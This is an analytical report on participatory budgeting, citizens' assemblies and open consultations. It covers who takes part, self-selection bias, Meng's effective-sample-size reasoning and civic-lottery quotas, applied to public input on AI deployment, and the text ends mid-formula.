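# Consulting citizens on AI deployment: what participatory budgeting and deliberative mini-publics show about who takes part and whether it changes decisions

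## Mini-publics, participatory budgeting and AI deployment decisions

Participatory budgeting and mini-publics bring ordinary residents into public decisions that politicians and officials would otherwise make alone. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and choose, usually every year, which ones to fund from a set part of a public budget. In a mini-public, organisers draw a group of ordinary people by lot so that it resembles a population, and the group learns about a question, discusses it and gives a considered view. Cities and governments have used both for decades. Public bodies and AI developers (the companies that build AI models and decide on their release and default behaviour) now borrow from these methods when they ask people how AI should be used. But most of the evidence on the results of such exercises still comes from decisions about budgets, roads, hospitals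 and constitutions.

### Participatory budgeting

Participatory budgeting began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.2 million people, after Olívio Dutra of the Workers' Party became mayor. Dutra wanted to move public money towards the poor and weaken a system in which influential locals traded votes for favours. Neighbourhood assemblies debated what their districts needed, and further committees combined the district lists into a city budget. Porto Alegre's leaders suspended the process in 2017, but by then it had spread widely. The OECD's guidelines on citizen participation put the number of participatory budgets worldwide at more than 11,000 (OECD (2022)).

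That total covers quite different processes. In what the OECD calls project-based processes, residents' ideas compete for a fixed sum. In budget-cycle processes, residents comment on the whole budget or sit on the body that reviews it. In one Oregon county, for example, five residents sit on the budget committee with five elected commissioners. The European Parliament (2024) describes a similar range, from advanced forms of consultation to types of direct democracy.

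In a typical project-based cycle, the council sets the budget and often divides it between districts. Paris has allocated as much as 100 million euros a year, while Czech municipalities in 2018 committed about 0.6% of their spending. Residents then submit ideas at meetings or online. Portugal, which runs a national version, also takes them at public libraries and staffed service counters. District representatives, some elected and some volunteers, review the ideas with officials and experts, who turn the feasible ones into a shortlist. Residents vote on the shortlist, a counting rule determines which projects win within the budget, and the city carries them out. The cycle is nominally yearly but can take longer. Barcelona held its second edition in 2025, four years after its first. Over six days in May, 48,796 residents cast 211,812 votes and picked 76 projects, according to Ajuntament de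 Barcelona's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025).

Officials keep a good deal of control throughout. They choose the sum, they help decide what counts as feasible, and they do the building.

### Mini-publics

*Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė, 2020), written for the OECD, traces the mini-public to several inventors. Ned Crosby, an American, designed the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. In a citizens' jury, 12 to 24 people meet for three to six consecutive days to consider a policy or evaluate candidates for office. Also in the 1970s, Peter Dienel of the University of Wuppertal in Germany developed the planning cell, in which several groups of about 24 people work in parallel, mostly on urban planning, and hold small-group discussions without a facilitator.

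Denmark's contribution matters most for AI. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology created the consensus conference, in which about 16 people prepare questions over a weekend, put them to a panel of experts and then write recommendations, marking the points on which everyone agrees. The method grew out of technology assessment, and organisers have used it on subjects such as gene technology in food. Asking a random group of laypeople about an unfamiliar technology is therefore a fairly old idea, though Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, found that technology was a frequent topic between 1995 and 2005 and became less common afterwards.

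The other two formats came later. James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Hundreds of people answer the same survey before and after a day or two of discussion, and the result is the change in their answers rather than a set of joint recommendations. The citizens' assembly followed in 2004, when the government of British Columbia, in Canada, asked randomly selected residents to design a new electoral system because party loyalties might have influenced politicians' own proposals.

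The term "citizens' assembly" has a strict and a looser sense. In the OECD's strict sense, assemblies average 90 people and almost 19 days of meetings spread over about 11 months. Česnulaitytė counted only six of them up to 2019, compared with 115 citizens' juries and panels, which average 34 people and about four days. Many practitioners have since used the name for these smaller events too. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from a non-profit institute that promotes the method, treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as local names for the same thing. In this looser sense, a citizens' assembly is a mini-public, usually of 30 to 150 people, that meets over several days and writes recommendations. People in parts of the United States call it a civic assembly.

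An assembly starts with an authority that has a hard question and, ideally, says in advance what it will do with the answer. Organisers send out random invitations and draw the members from those who accept, balancing the group on traits such as age and gender; practitioners call this a civic lottery. In the opening sessions, members learn about the issue by hearing from and questioning experts, interest groups and people it affects. Members can ask for more speakers if they think something is missing, which is one reason for spreading the meetings over weeks. Often independent researchers have assembled the evidence beforehand. Members then weigh the options and draft recommendations, while trained facilitators try to make sure that everyone gets to speak. All members vote on the final text, most commonly by majority, and a minority report often records the dissent. The authority receives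 the recommendations in public and replies to them.

Česnulaitytė put the average cost at about 1.8 million euros for an assembly in the strict sense and 67,000 euros for a jury or panel.

The latest OECD count, in *Innovative public participation*, covers all these formats together and gives 733 cases in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. A 2025 OECD report counts only member countries and finds 716 cases in 28 of them, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected people. The yearly number peaked at 62 in 2021, and 70% of the cases from 2021 to 2023 were local or regional. These totals are probably minimums, since the OECD has never presented its collection as complete. *2025 review* (2026) summarises a separate count for Germany, which may well use looser criteria, of more than 400 mini-publics to date and 58 launched or completed in 2025. The OECD collects only processes that public authorities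 commission, so it leaves out mini-publics that companies commission for their own purposes, a gap that matters for AI.

### How both differ from open consultation

Most governments that ask the public for its views use a simpler method, the open consultation, which anyone may answer online, in writing or at a meeting. The government usually chooses the issue, writes the questions and runs the process. When Chile began work on a new constitution in 2015, an online questionnaire drew 90,804 responses, and by official figures 204,000 people joined local meetings. But the OECD warns that the results are not statistically representative of the population, and that written comment periods favour established organisations, which have the time and staff to prepare a submission. Consultations produce many separate opinions, which officials then interpret.

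Participatory budgeting is also usually open to anyone in the territory, so it has the same problem of self-selection, in that people who choose to take part may differ from those who don't. But it ends with participants choosing how to spend real money, and their choice is often binding. Nobody can join a mini-public just by turning up, and its members have time to learn before they give a view, but that view is normally only advice. Roughly speaking, participatory budgeting gives participants more power than a mini-public does, but it is weaker on who takes part.

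### Arnstein's ladder

In urban planning, Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked forms of participation by how far citizens determine the outcome, using eight rungs in three groups. To Arnstein, participation meant redistributing power to people who had none. Gaber (2019), in *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"*, traces the article to her earlier job as chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

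| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme or institution themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise; officials keep the right to decide |
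| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions, with no assurance that they will count |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about plans, with no channel back |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials set out to "cure" the residents and leave the problem alone |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials use residents on committees to display support |

The distinction between informing, consulting and deciding is enough for most purposes, and Arnstein's cases show how much the three can differ. In Providence, Rhode Island, officials informed residents. They planned six playgrounds for small children, four in the white half of a neighbourhood and two in the black half. When black representatives objected, an official answered with a technical account of land costs that most residents could not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. The case in New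 Haven, Connecticut, was consulting at its worst. Officials presented a finished grant proposal to 300 residents and called for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. In Philadelphia, residents gained a share in deciding. They threatened to protest against the city's application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money to hire their own staff, and the right to hold up any plan until the two sides had settled their differences, though the city council kept the final veto under federal law.

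Governments describe these forms of participation more favourably than Arnstein did. OECD's *Citizen participation* distinguishes information, consultation and engagement. In engagement, citizens help to set the agenda and propose options, but the authority in many cases keeps the final decision. Arnstein would have called much of that placation. A citizens' assembly whose sponsor can shelve the report belongs on the same rung, however good the discussion was. A binding participatory budget comes closer to delegated power, but citizens control only a sum that someone else chose.

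The ladder has limits, several of which Arnstein conceded. Neither officials nor poor residents are a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. A more serious problem is that formal power does not always match actual effect. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who were paying high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the education scheme with new credit institutions, although nobody had handed over any power. A format's place on the ladder is therefore a reasonable first guess about its influence, but it needs checking case by case.

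### Three kinds of AI deployment decision

Arnstein expected "big business" to be the next target of demands for participation. Companies do hold much of the power over AI deployment, but not all of it. An AI deployment decision is a choice about whether, where, for whom or under what rules to use an AI system. These decisions fall into three kinds, and who makes them depends on the kind.

**Adoption by a public body.** A city buys software to sort housing applications, or a hospital trust brings in a tool that reads scans. A council, a minister or the head of an agency decides, within the limits of law and budget, and voters can eventually remove the politicians responsible. The evidence on participatory budgeting and mini-publics most closely matches this case, because the same kinds of bodies have run or commissioned them.

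**Release and default behaviour.** An AI developer decides whether to release a model, who can use it, and how it behaves by default, such as which requests it refuses or how it handles a political argument. The company's executives make these choices and answer to its board and owners. Governments can set legal limits, and business customers can adjust the model as far as the developer allows. Ordinary users can stop using the product but cannot vote anyone out, and people who are affected by the model but don't use it have neither option.

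**The pace of frontier development**, or how quickly companies build more capable models, is set before deployment, but it determines what there is to deploy and how long everyone else has to prepare. Each developer decides on its own training runs, investors and chip makers supply the means, and governments can speed the work up or slow it down through law and subsidy. What rivals do also affects what pace each developer thinks is viable. An assembly could therefore make a clear recommendation on pace that no single body is able to carry out.

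A consultation on AI, like one on playgrounds, should be judged partly by whether its participants resemble the people the decision affects, whoever holds the power to decide. In the US Model Cities programme, they often did not. A federal staff study in 1968 found that most cities were not working with groups that truly represented the neighbourhoods. Arnstein added that those involved came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest. Their consent to a plan was therefore weak evidence of what other residents wanted.

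The other test is uptake, meaning a change in the decision that would not have happened without the public input. Denver's credit institutions seem to qualify. Accepting a recommendation that the government already favoured does not count, and outsiders can rarely see what the government would have done otherwise. This is part of why the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes the impact of participation as often limited or difficult to assess. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one person in three expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation.

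## Who takes part when anyone may

In an open process the participants have picked themselves. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, adapt an old model of voting to describe the choice each person makes. Someone attends a public meeting if

B + D > C

where B is the benefit the person expects from influencing the decision, D is the satisfaction of speaking up, and C is the cost, such as a lost evening or a babysitter. A homeowner beside a proposed building site has a high B. A retired person often has a low C, and a shift worker with small children has a high one. The resulting bias can lie in who the participants are (age, income, ethnicity) and also in what they think, and a gap in one is a poor guide to the gap in the other.

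### Planning meetings

The best measurements come from urban planning, because planning boards record who spoke. Massachusetts requires detailed minutes of public meetings, and most towns around Boston include every speaker's name and address. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) collected planning and zoning board minutes from 2015 to 2017 in 97 of these cities and towns. They selected the hearings about projects of more than one home, coded each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

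The speakers were 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other voters, and 43% of them were women, compared with 51% of other voters. They had been registered at the same address for about 17 years rather than 12, and had voted in half of past elections rather than roughly a quarter. Party affiliation made no difference. The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property deeds for the 85 people who had spoken in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town's population and 22% of its speakers.

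Commenters were much more lopsided in opinion than in age or sex. About 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and 14.6% supported it. To compare commenters with the wider public, Einstein and colleagues used a 2010 referendum on whether to repeal a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning if they include enough affordable homes. In the same towns, 56% of voters chose to keep the law. In Cambridge, 80% voted to keep it, but only 40% of comments at hearings supported the proposed housing.

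Some of the gap probably arises because a person can favour affordable housing in general but object to a particular block next door. Self-selection is a plausible cause of much of the rest. The drawbacks of a new building fall on a few neighbours, who get a notice in the post, while the benefits are spread thinly across a region. Some of those benefits go to people who don't live in the town yet and will never hear of the meeting.

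Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted opposition. A board that had balanced its speakers by age and sex would probably still have heard mostly opponents, so quotas or weighting may not make an open process representative.

The pandemic moved these hearings onto video calls, which made them easier to attend. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for March to September 2020 in *Still Muted*. Homeowners' share of online speakers was 25 percentage points higher than their share of voters, and the gap was 22 points for people over 50 and 13 points for white people. Among online speakers, 13% supported new housing and 61% opposed it, almost the same as in person. This evidence on whether easier access helps is weaker than it looks, because 2020 was an unusual year and was hardest on renters and young parents.

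California provides a better test. There, 96 cities in Martin and Venugopal's sample offered live remote comment during the pandemic, and 61 later withdrew it, often for mundane reasons such as an expired software contract. Because they did so at different times between 2021 and 2024, cities that had withdrawn it could be compared with cities that had not yet done so. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were.

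The same study covers 115 cities and over 100,000 speakers whom the researchers matched to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Speakers were on average four years older than other voters, and 62% of them were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other voters. About a quarter of speakers spoke at more than one meeting, and they made 62% of all appearances. Speakers were no more representative of the population overall in cities with more participation. The age gap tended to be larger there, the racial gap was about the same, and only the gender gap was smaller.

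On housing, though, the Californian results differ from those in Massachusetts. Comments on land use leaned slightly towards development, averaging 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two results may not conflict, because the Californian figure counts developers and their representatives as members of the public, and a city council handles different business from a zoning board. Even so, self-selection can favour either supporters or opponents of a plan, depending on who has something at stake and who organises.

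Members of the public who speak may also get little time. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used an AI model to label the voices in recordings from five US cities and found that the public's median share of speaking time was 10%.

### Participatory budgeting

Voting in a participatory budget takes minutes, and cities often open it to teenagers and non-citizens, but turnout is low. In Boston's early 2026 vote, 4,919 residents took part, or 7.3 per thousand, according to the Boston Office of Participatory Budgeting's *Ideas in Action Cycle 2 Evaluation 2025-26 Voting Report* (2026). In New York's 2014–15 round, 51,362 people in 24 council districts voted on how to spend about $32 million, an average of about 2,100 voters per district.

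Paris has done better. Turnout there rose from 1.83% of residents in 2014 to 6.46% in 2019, when 143,489 people voted, according to an audit by the city's own inspectorate (Inspection générale de la Ville de Paris, *Rapport relatif au budget participatif et son appropriation par les Parisiens*, 2020). Turnout has grown only modestly since. The city counted just over 142,000 voters in 2024 (Ville de Paris, *11ème édition du Budget Participatif*, 2025) and 162,395 votes in 2025 (Ville de Paris, *Les lauréats 2025*, 2025).

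In some cities, participatory budgeting voters resemble the population fairly closely, even though turnout is low enough to allow almost any skew. The fullest data come from New York, where the Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget* analysed a random sample of 7,420 of the more than 22,000 surveys that voters filled in. People of colour made up 57% of participatory budgeting voters, 66% of residents and 47% of voters in local elections, so the process was less skewed by race than an ordinary election. The share earning under $50,000 was nearly the same among voters (44%) as among residents (45%). Immigrants were underrepresented, at 28% of voters and 38% of residents. Nearly a quarter of voters could not easily have voted in a regular election, mostly because they were under 18 or not citizens. The survey was voluntary, so these figures also reflect who chose to fill it in.

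Public Agenda, a US research organisation, found a similar pattern across North American cities in 2016. Route Fifty's *Local Participatory Budgeting Might Not Be 'One Size Fits All'* (2016) reported that low-income households voted at or above their share of the population in most places, while people aged 18 to 44 and people with less formal education were underrepresented. Black residents voted at or above their share in nearly all communities, and women cast 62% of surveyed votes, according to PublicCEO.

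In Boston, by contrast, most voters were white and in their 20s and 30s. Both groups were overrepresented relative to the city's population, and voters tended to report higher incomes than the city as a whole. Turnout was 18.3 voters per thousand residents in Jamaica Plain and 2.8 in Roxbury. The charts in the city's evaluation contradict its summary, which states that voters "represented Boston residents".

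A likely reason for the difference is how each city reached people. In Boston 91% of voters voted online. New York's survey asked voters how they had heard about the vote, and the answers sort them sharply:

| How voters heard of the New York vote | People of colour | Earned under $50,000 | Born outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online or social media | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| Council member | 43% | 32% | 20% |
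| Community group | 67% | 56% | not given |
| Someone at the door | 71% | 57% | 32% |
| School | 75% | not given | 40% |
| All voters | 57% | 44% | 28% |
| All residents of the districts | 66% | 45% | 38% |

Door-knocking and community groups reached the people whom online outreach missed. They are also more work, and New York's districts used door-knocking less than any other outreach method for the opening assemblies. The pattern was similar on a smaller scale in Boston, where 439 paper ballots, collected largely through community organisations, reached Haitian, Chinese and Brazilian residents, young people and poorer households. But one social media post by an advocacy group brought in about 400 extra votes, nearly as many as the paper ballots.

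Online voting did not drive the growth in Paris either. Between 2015 and 2019 the number of online voters fell from 41,436 to 38,848, while the number who used a ballot box rose from 25,434 to 104,641, or 73% of the total. Officials put boxes in working-class neighbourhoods and sent canvassers into the streets, and the inspectorate credits physical voting with much of the rise. Whether physical voting made the electorate more typical is harder to know, because the city recorded the age of online voters only and knows little about the roughly three-quarters who used a ballot box. Among online voters in 2016, 68% were between 25 and 54, according to Apur's *In 2016, 7% of the Parisian population took part*. Turnout that year was lower in the western districts, which are generally richer, so wealthy residents don't seem to have dominated the vote.

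Voting is also the least demanding step. Proposing a project takes more effort, and developing one with officials takes months. Somerville, a small city next to Boston, got 708 ideas from 416 people. SomerStat's *Somerville Participatory Budgeting Participant Demographics* shows that homeowners and white residents were overrepresented among them, while renters and Hispanic residents were underrepresented. In New York, fewer than half of the people who signed up to develop proposals attended most of the meetings. Organisations can offset some of this imbalance. In Paris, nearly a quarter of the groups that submitted projects in 2019 were based in working-class neighbourhoods, where 16% of Parisians live.

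### Why Porto Alegre was different

Porto Alegre is the usual counter-example to the expectation that open meetings will fill with educated professionals. Surveys of its assemblies in the 1990s found that people with low incomes and little schooling attended at or above their share of the city's population, even though the meetings took up whole evenings.

Researchers have offered several explanations, which can be sorted using the inequality B + D > C. The most obvious is material benefit, B. The assemblies decided on sewers, water connections and paved roads, which richer districts already had, so the poor, unusually, had the most to gain. The rules for dividing the budget favoured districts with the greatest needs, and a neighbourhood that brought more people to an assembly also got more delegates. Attendance was modest at first and grew after residents saw the first works completed, which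 fits this explanation well.

Outreach is another possible explanation. The city sent paid organisers into neighbourhoods without an active residents' association to help people prepare demands. The meetings also took place nearby and often built on associations that existed before the Workers' Party took office. This made it easier to attend, and many people came with neighbours rather than alone.

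Porto Alegre did all of these things at once, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most. The New York figures are evidence that outreach matters, but they are little help in judging the effect of money, since the projects there were mostly small and none was on the scale of a sewer system. If high stakes were the main cause, a city that copies the assemblies but attaches only a token sum should expect ordinary self-selection to return. It returned even in Porto Alegre at the next level up, where the councillors elected by the assemblies were more often men, and better educated, than the people who attended.

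### Mass comments, fake and AI-written

An online comment form lets people take part with almost no effort, but it also makes it easier to submit thousands of comments under other people's names.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million, a record. New York's attorney general investigated and found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

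Fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality came from both sides. About 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's personal details, which used prizes to lure people, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). The firms then impersonated millions of people, and half a million fake letters also went to Congress. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) noted that investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. One college student in California submitted about 7.7 million comments against repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

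The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably didn't cause that, since its chairman already favoured repeal. US agencies must consider the substance of comments but don't have to count them like votes. The fakes did make the docket a less reliable record of public opinion. Some four million comments remained once the fakes were excluded, and even those came from people who cared enough to write or had been prompted by a campaign.

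Mass campaigns used to be recognizable by their repeated wording, but AI can write every comment differently, and at least one campaign has used it on a large scale. In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances and received tens of thousands of emails. Public records and the authority's staff confirmed that an AI-powered platform had generated more than 20,000 comments against the plan, according to *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The board rejected the plan, and the emails may have influenced its vote. AI-written comments can still express the views of real residents, just as signed form letters did.

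Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that such campaigns had become common on energy projects and environmental rules, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them out. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post written by an AI model, reports that a program for detecting AI text flagged very few comments in two recent FCC proceedings. However, one of those proceedings had only 61 comments and concerned the technical side of telephone networks. The difference probably depends on whether someone has a reason to run a campaign.

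AI might also make comments more representative by helping people who find official documents hard to read. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment that gives this idea limited support. Participants drafted comments with and without an AI model. With it, people at every level of education found writing much easier and produced comments that were rated more highly, but they understood the policy no better. Education remained the best predictor of understanding. A well-written comment has therefore become weaker evidence that its author knows the subject.

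Agencies are also using AI to read the public comments they receive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting or opposing a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The tool makes it easy to tally support and opposition, but the tally has little value because the commenters are self-selected.

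### Why more answers don't cure the bias

It is natural to think that a large enough response must be roughly right. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how wrong this can be. Let f be the share of the population that answers, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding a given opinion. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, ρ is zero. The error in the volunteers' average is then

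error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how divided people are. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate:

n ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose 10,000 people out of 10 million answer an open consultation, and ρ is 0.01. Then f is 0.001, f/(1−f) is almost the same, and 1/ρ² is 10,000. Multiplying the last two gives an effective sample size of about 10, so the volunteers' answers are about as informative as those of ten people drawn at random.

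When hardly anyone answers a consultation, even a strong tendency for supporters to answer more often than opponents produces only a small correlation. If the public is split evenly, ρ = 0.01 means that about 13 in every 10,000 supporters answer, compared with about 7 in every 10,000 opponents. This ratio of nearly two to one is hardly unusual for a contested subject. The consultation would show 66% support when the true figure is 50%, and a naive margin of error for 10,000 answers would be one percentage point either way.

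Meng used the 2016 US presidential election as an example. Answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have given an estimate of Donald Trump's support no better than one from a random sample of about 400, because Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which having more data makes people more confident in a misleading result.

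The Massachusetts hearings give some idea of how poorly speakers at open meetings can represent public opinion. The referendum had 56% in favour, compared with 19% of the hearing comments that took a side. If the referendum reflects true opinion, the effective sample size of all those speakers is about two, meaning that they are about as accurate a guide to what the public wants as a random sample of two people. This calculation is rough because the referendum asked a different question, but even if self-selection explains just half of the gap, the effective sample size is still only about seven.

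A larger turnout helps a little if ρ stays the same. In the example above, doubling the response to 20,000 would raise the effective sample from 10 to 20. To match a random sample of 1,000, the organisers would need about 909,000 answers, or one person in eleven. The effective sample depends on the share of the population that answers, so the same number of volunteers gives a smaller one in a bigger country. But ρ may well change. An advertising push or an angry post can bring in more people like those already taking part, as the Californian cities with large turnouts and large age gaps suggest, and the extra answers can then make the estimate worse.

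Organisers also need an outside benchmark to estimate ρ, such as an election result or a good random survey, and if they had one on the same question, they would have little need for the consultation. Adjusting the answers for age or income helps only as far as those traits explain who answers and what they think. In Massachusetts, age and sex explained little of the opposition.

### When to invite everyone

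Self-selection does less harm, and can even be useful, when an open process has a purpose other than estimating what a population wants.

Finding problems doesn't require many participants, because one resident who knows that a street floods can report it. At the Massachusetts hearings, almost 15% of opposing comments raised flooding, often naming particular roads and basements, and an engineer in Andover criticized a developer's traffic figures in detail. These speakers had a motive to find fault, but a board can check a claim about drainage whatever the motive behind it. The Denver planners Arnstein describes likewise learned about shopkeepers' credit from the residents who used it. In an open consultation on an AI system, a benefits claimant whom the software wrongly rejected could report a problem that satisfied users may not know about.

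Another good reason to invite everyone is to hear from the people a decision affects most, who may be very few. If a policy badly harms one resident in 1,000, a randomly drawn group of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. An open invitation lets them come forward. Their higher stakes make a count of participants' views a poor measure of public opinion, but are also the reason to listen to them. Many would also say that people have a right to speak before officials make a decision about their home or livelihood, even if those who speak are unrepresentative of the public.

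Open calls are also a good source of proposals. Parisians submitted 2,079 ideas for the 2025 budget, and being a homeowner doesn't make someone's idea for a playground any worse.

But organisers still hear only about the problems of people who came. The boards around Boston learned a lot about traffic from existing residents, and much less about the needs of people who might have moved into the new homes. Outreach like New York's can bring in a wider range of people. To learn how common a problem is, or whether most people would accept a remedy, organisers have to approach people who did not volunteer.

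## How random invitations and quotas correct for self-selection

A civic lottery begins with letters to a random sample of the population, and the people who accept form the pool. The organisers then use quotas to draw the panel, the group that meets, from this pool. A quota sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given trait. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

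Random invitations prevent friends or campaigns from recruiting participants. But recipients still decide whether to reply, and few do. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically 2% to 5% accept. For Climate Assembly UK, a national citizens' assembly in 2020, the non-profit Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 random households containing about 60,000 eligible people. About 2.9% of those people (1,715) joined the pool for the 110 seats. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to accept.

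Some organisers have had higher acceptance rates. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, lists rates of 7.4% for British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, about 20% for British citizens' juries and about 30% for local juries in Spain. These rates are only roughly comparable because organisers calculate them in very different ways, but even in Spain about 70% of the people invited did not accept.

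As in an open consultation, a low response does harm only if the people who accept differ from those who refuse.

### Who declines, and why

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had refused to join one of three Belgian mini-publics. The G1000 brought 704 people together for a day in 2011, the G100 lasted a weekend in one municipality, and the Climate Citizens Parliament met over three weekends in the province of Luxembourg. The first two recruited by phone and the third by letter, yet all three had acceptance rates of about 3%. Of the G100's 47 participants, only three were recruited through the random phone calls. The rest came through friends, family and advertisements, so it was in practice an open meeting.

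People who refused often said they wanted to keep their weekends for family or work, had something else on that day, or thought the event would change nothing. Less often, they said they didn't know enough, disliked speaking in groups, or distrusted anything connected with politicians. A construction worker said he would give his opinion on a new roundabout but not on social security. An audience had once laughed at something a retired man said, and he did not want that to happen again.

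Scheduling conflicts are close to random, but most of the other reasons go with traits that may affect a person's opinions. Organisers would find it hard to set quotas for these traits, because censuses don't measure shyness or distrust. Feeling that one doesn't know enough is probably more common when the subject is as technical as AI. Interviews with 34 people can't show how common each reason is, and the most withdrawn people are probably missing, since everyone interviewed had agreed to talk to a researcher.

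American survey evidence is more encouraging. In *Who Wants To Deliberate*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) tested an influential claim that most people would rather avoid politics and take part only to keep corrupt politicians in check. If so, people should lose interest as politics becomes cleaner. The researchers asked 404 people whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if they had more. Only 8% answered as the claim predicts, while 62% said they would be more interested if politics were cleaner and 30% gave the same answer both times.

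Neblo and colleagues also ran two larger studies, one on hypothetical discussion sessions and one with real invitations to an online discussion with people's own member of Congress. The people least likely to take part in ordinary party politics were the most interested in deliberating. This suggests that a random invitation can reach people an open meeting would not.

However, earlier studies that Jacquet reviews found that people who join mini-publics are somewhat older, better educated, more often male and more interested in politics than the population. These gaps are smaller than in conventional political activity, so the two sets of findings are compatible. An evening online is also less demanding than three weekends. Those who accept seem to be drawn partly by the experience itself. In *The Role and the Future of Deliberative Mini-publics*, Jacquet found that participants' motives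 included meeting people, learning and a sense of civic duty, so people who don't enjoy such things will be scarce in most pools.

### How quotas restore equal chances

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, A and B. Members of A accept 4% of invitations and members of B accept 1%. The organisers send 10,000 letters and want a panel of 40.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
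| Share who accept | 4% | 1% |
| Volunteers in the pool | 200 | 50 |
| **Plain draw from the pool** | | |
| Seats | about 32 | about 8 |
| Chance of a seat for each person invited | 0.64% | 0.16% |
| **Draw with quotas** | | |
| Seats | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a seat for each volunteer | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of a seat for each person invited | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A plain draw from the volunteers tends to give the panel the same bias as the pool. With quotas, a volunteer from B is four times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer from A, which exactly offsets the fact that people in B are a quarter as likely to volunteer. Everyone who received a letter then has the same 0.4% chance of a seat, as if the organisers had picked 40 of the 10,000 at random and all 40 had agreed.

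The general rule uses each person's own probability of accepting. If person i joins the pool with probability q<sub>i</sub>, organisers should select from the pool in proportion to 1/q<sub>i</sub>. For a panel of k people, volunteer i's chance of a seat is

k × (1/q<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (the sum of 1/q<sub>j</sub> over every volunteer j in the pool)

In the example, 1/q is 25 for a volunteer from A and 100 for one from B, so each volunteer in effect represents that many people who got the letter. The sum over the pool is 200 × 25 + 50 × 100 = 10,000. The volunteers' chances of selection are therefore 40 × 25/10,000 = 10% for A and 40 × 100/10,000 = 40% for B, the same as with quotas. Multiplying by q<sub>i</sub>, the chance of being in the pool, cancels the 1/q<sub>i</sub> and gives everybody a 0.4% chance of selection.

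People who would never accept an invitation have a q<sub>i</sub> of zero, so the rule can't select them. It can only compensate by giving extra weight to similar people who do accept.

### Estimating q when refusers are invisible

Organisers know the traits of the people who joined the pool but nothing about those who ignored the invitation. If 80% of the pool comes from group A, then A may make up 80% of the population, or its members may accept more readily.

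A survey of the general population can show which it is. In the example, 250 of 10,000 people accepted, or 2.5% overall. Group A is 80% of the pool but 50% of the population, so its acceptance rate is 2.5% × 80/50 = 4%. Group B's rate is 2.5% × 20/50 = 1%.

With many traits at once, most combinations are too rare in a survey for this simple division. Flanigan and colleagues instead assumed that each trait brings its own independent chance of a reason to refuse, and that a person accepts only if no such reason arises:

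q<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> × β(i's age group) × β(i's gender) × β(i's education) × …

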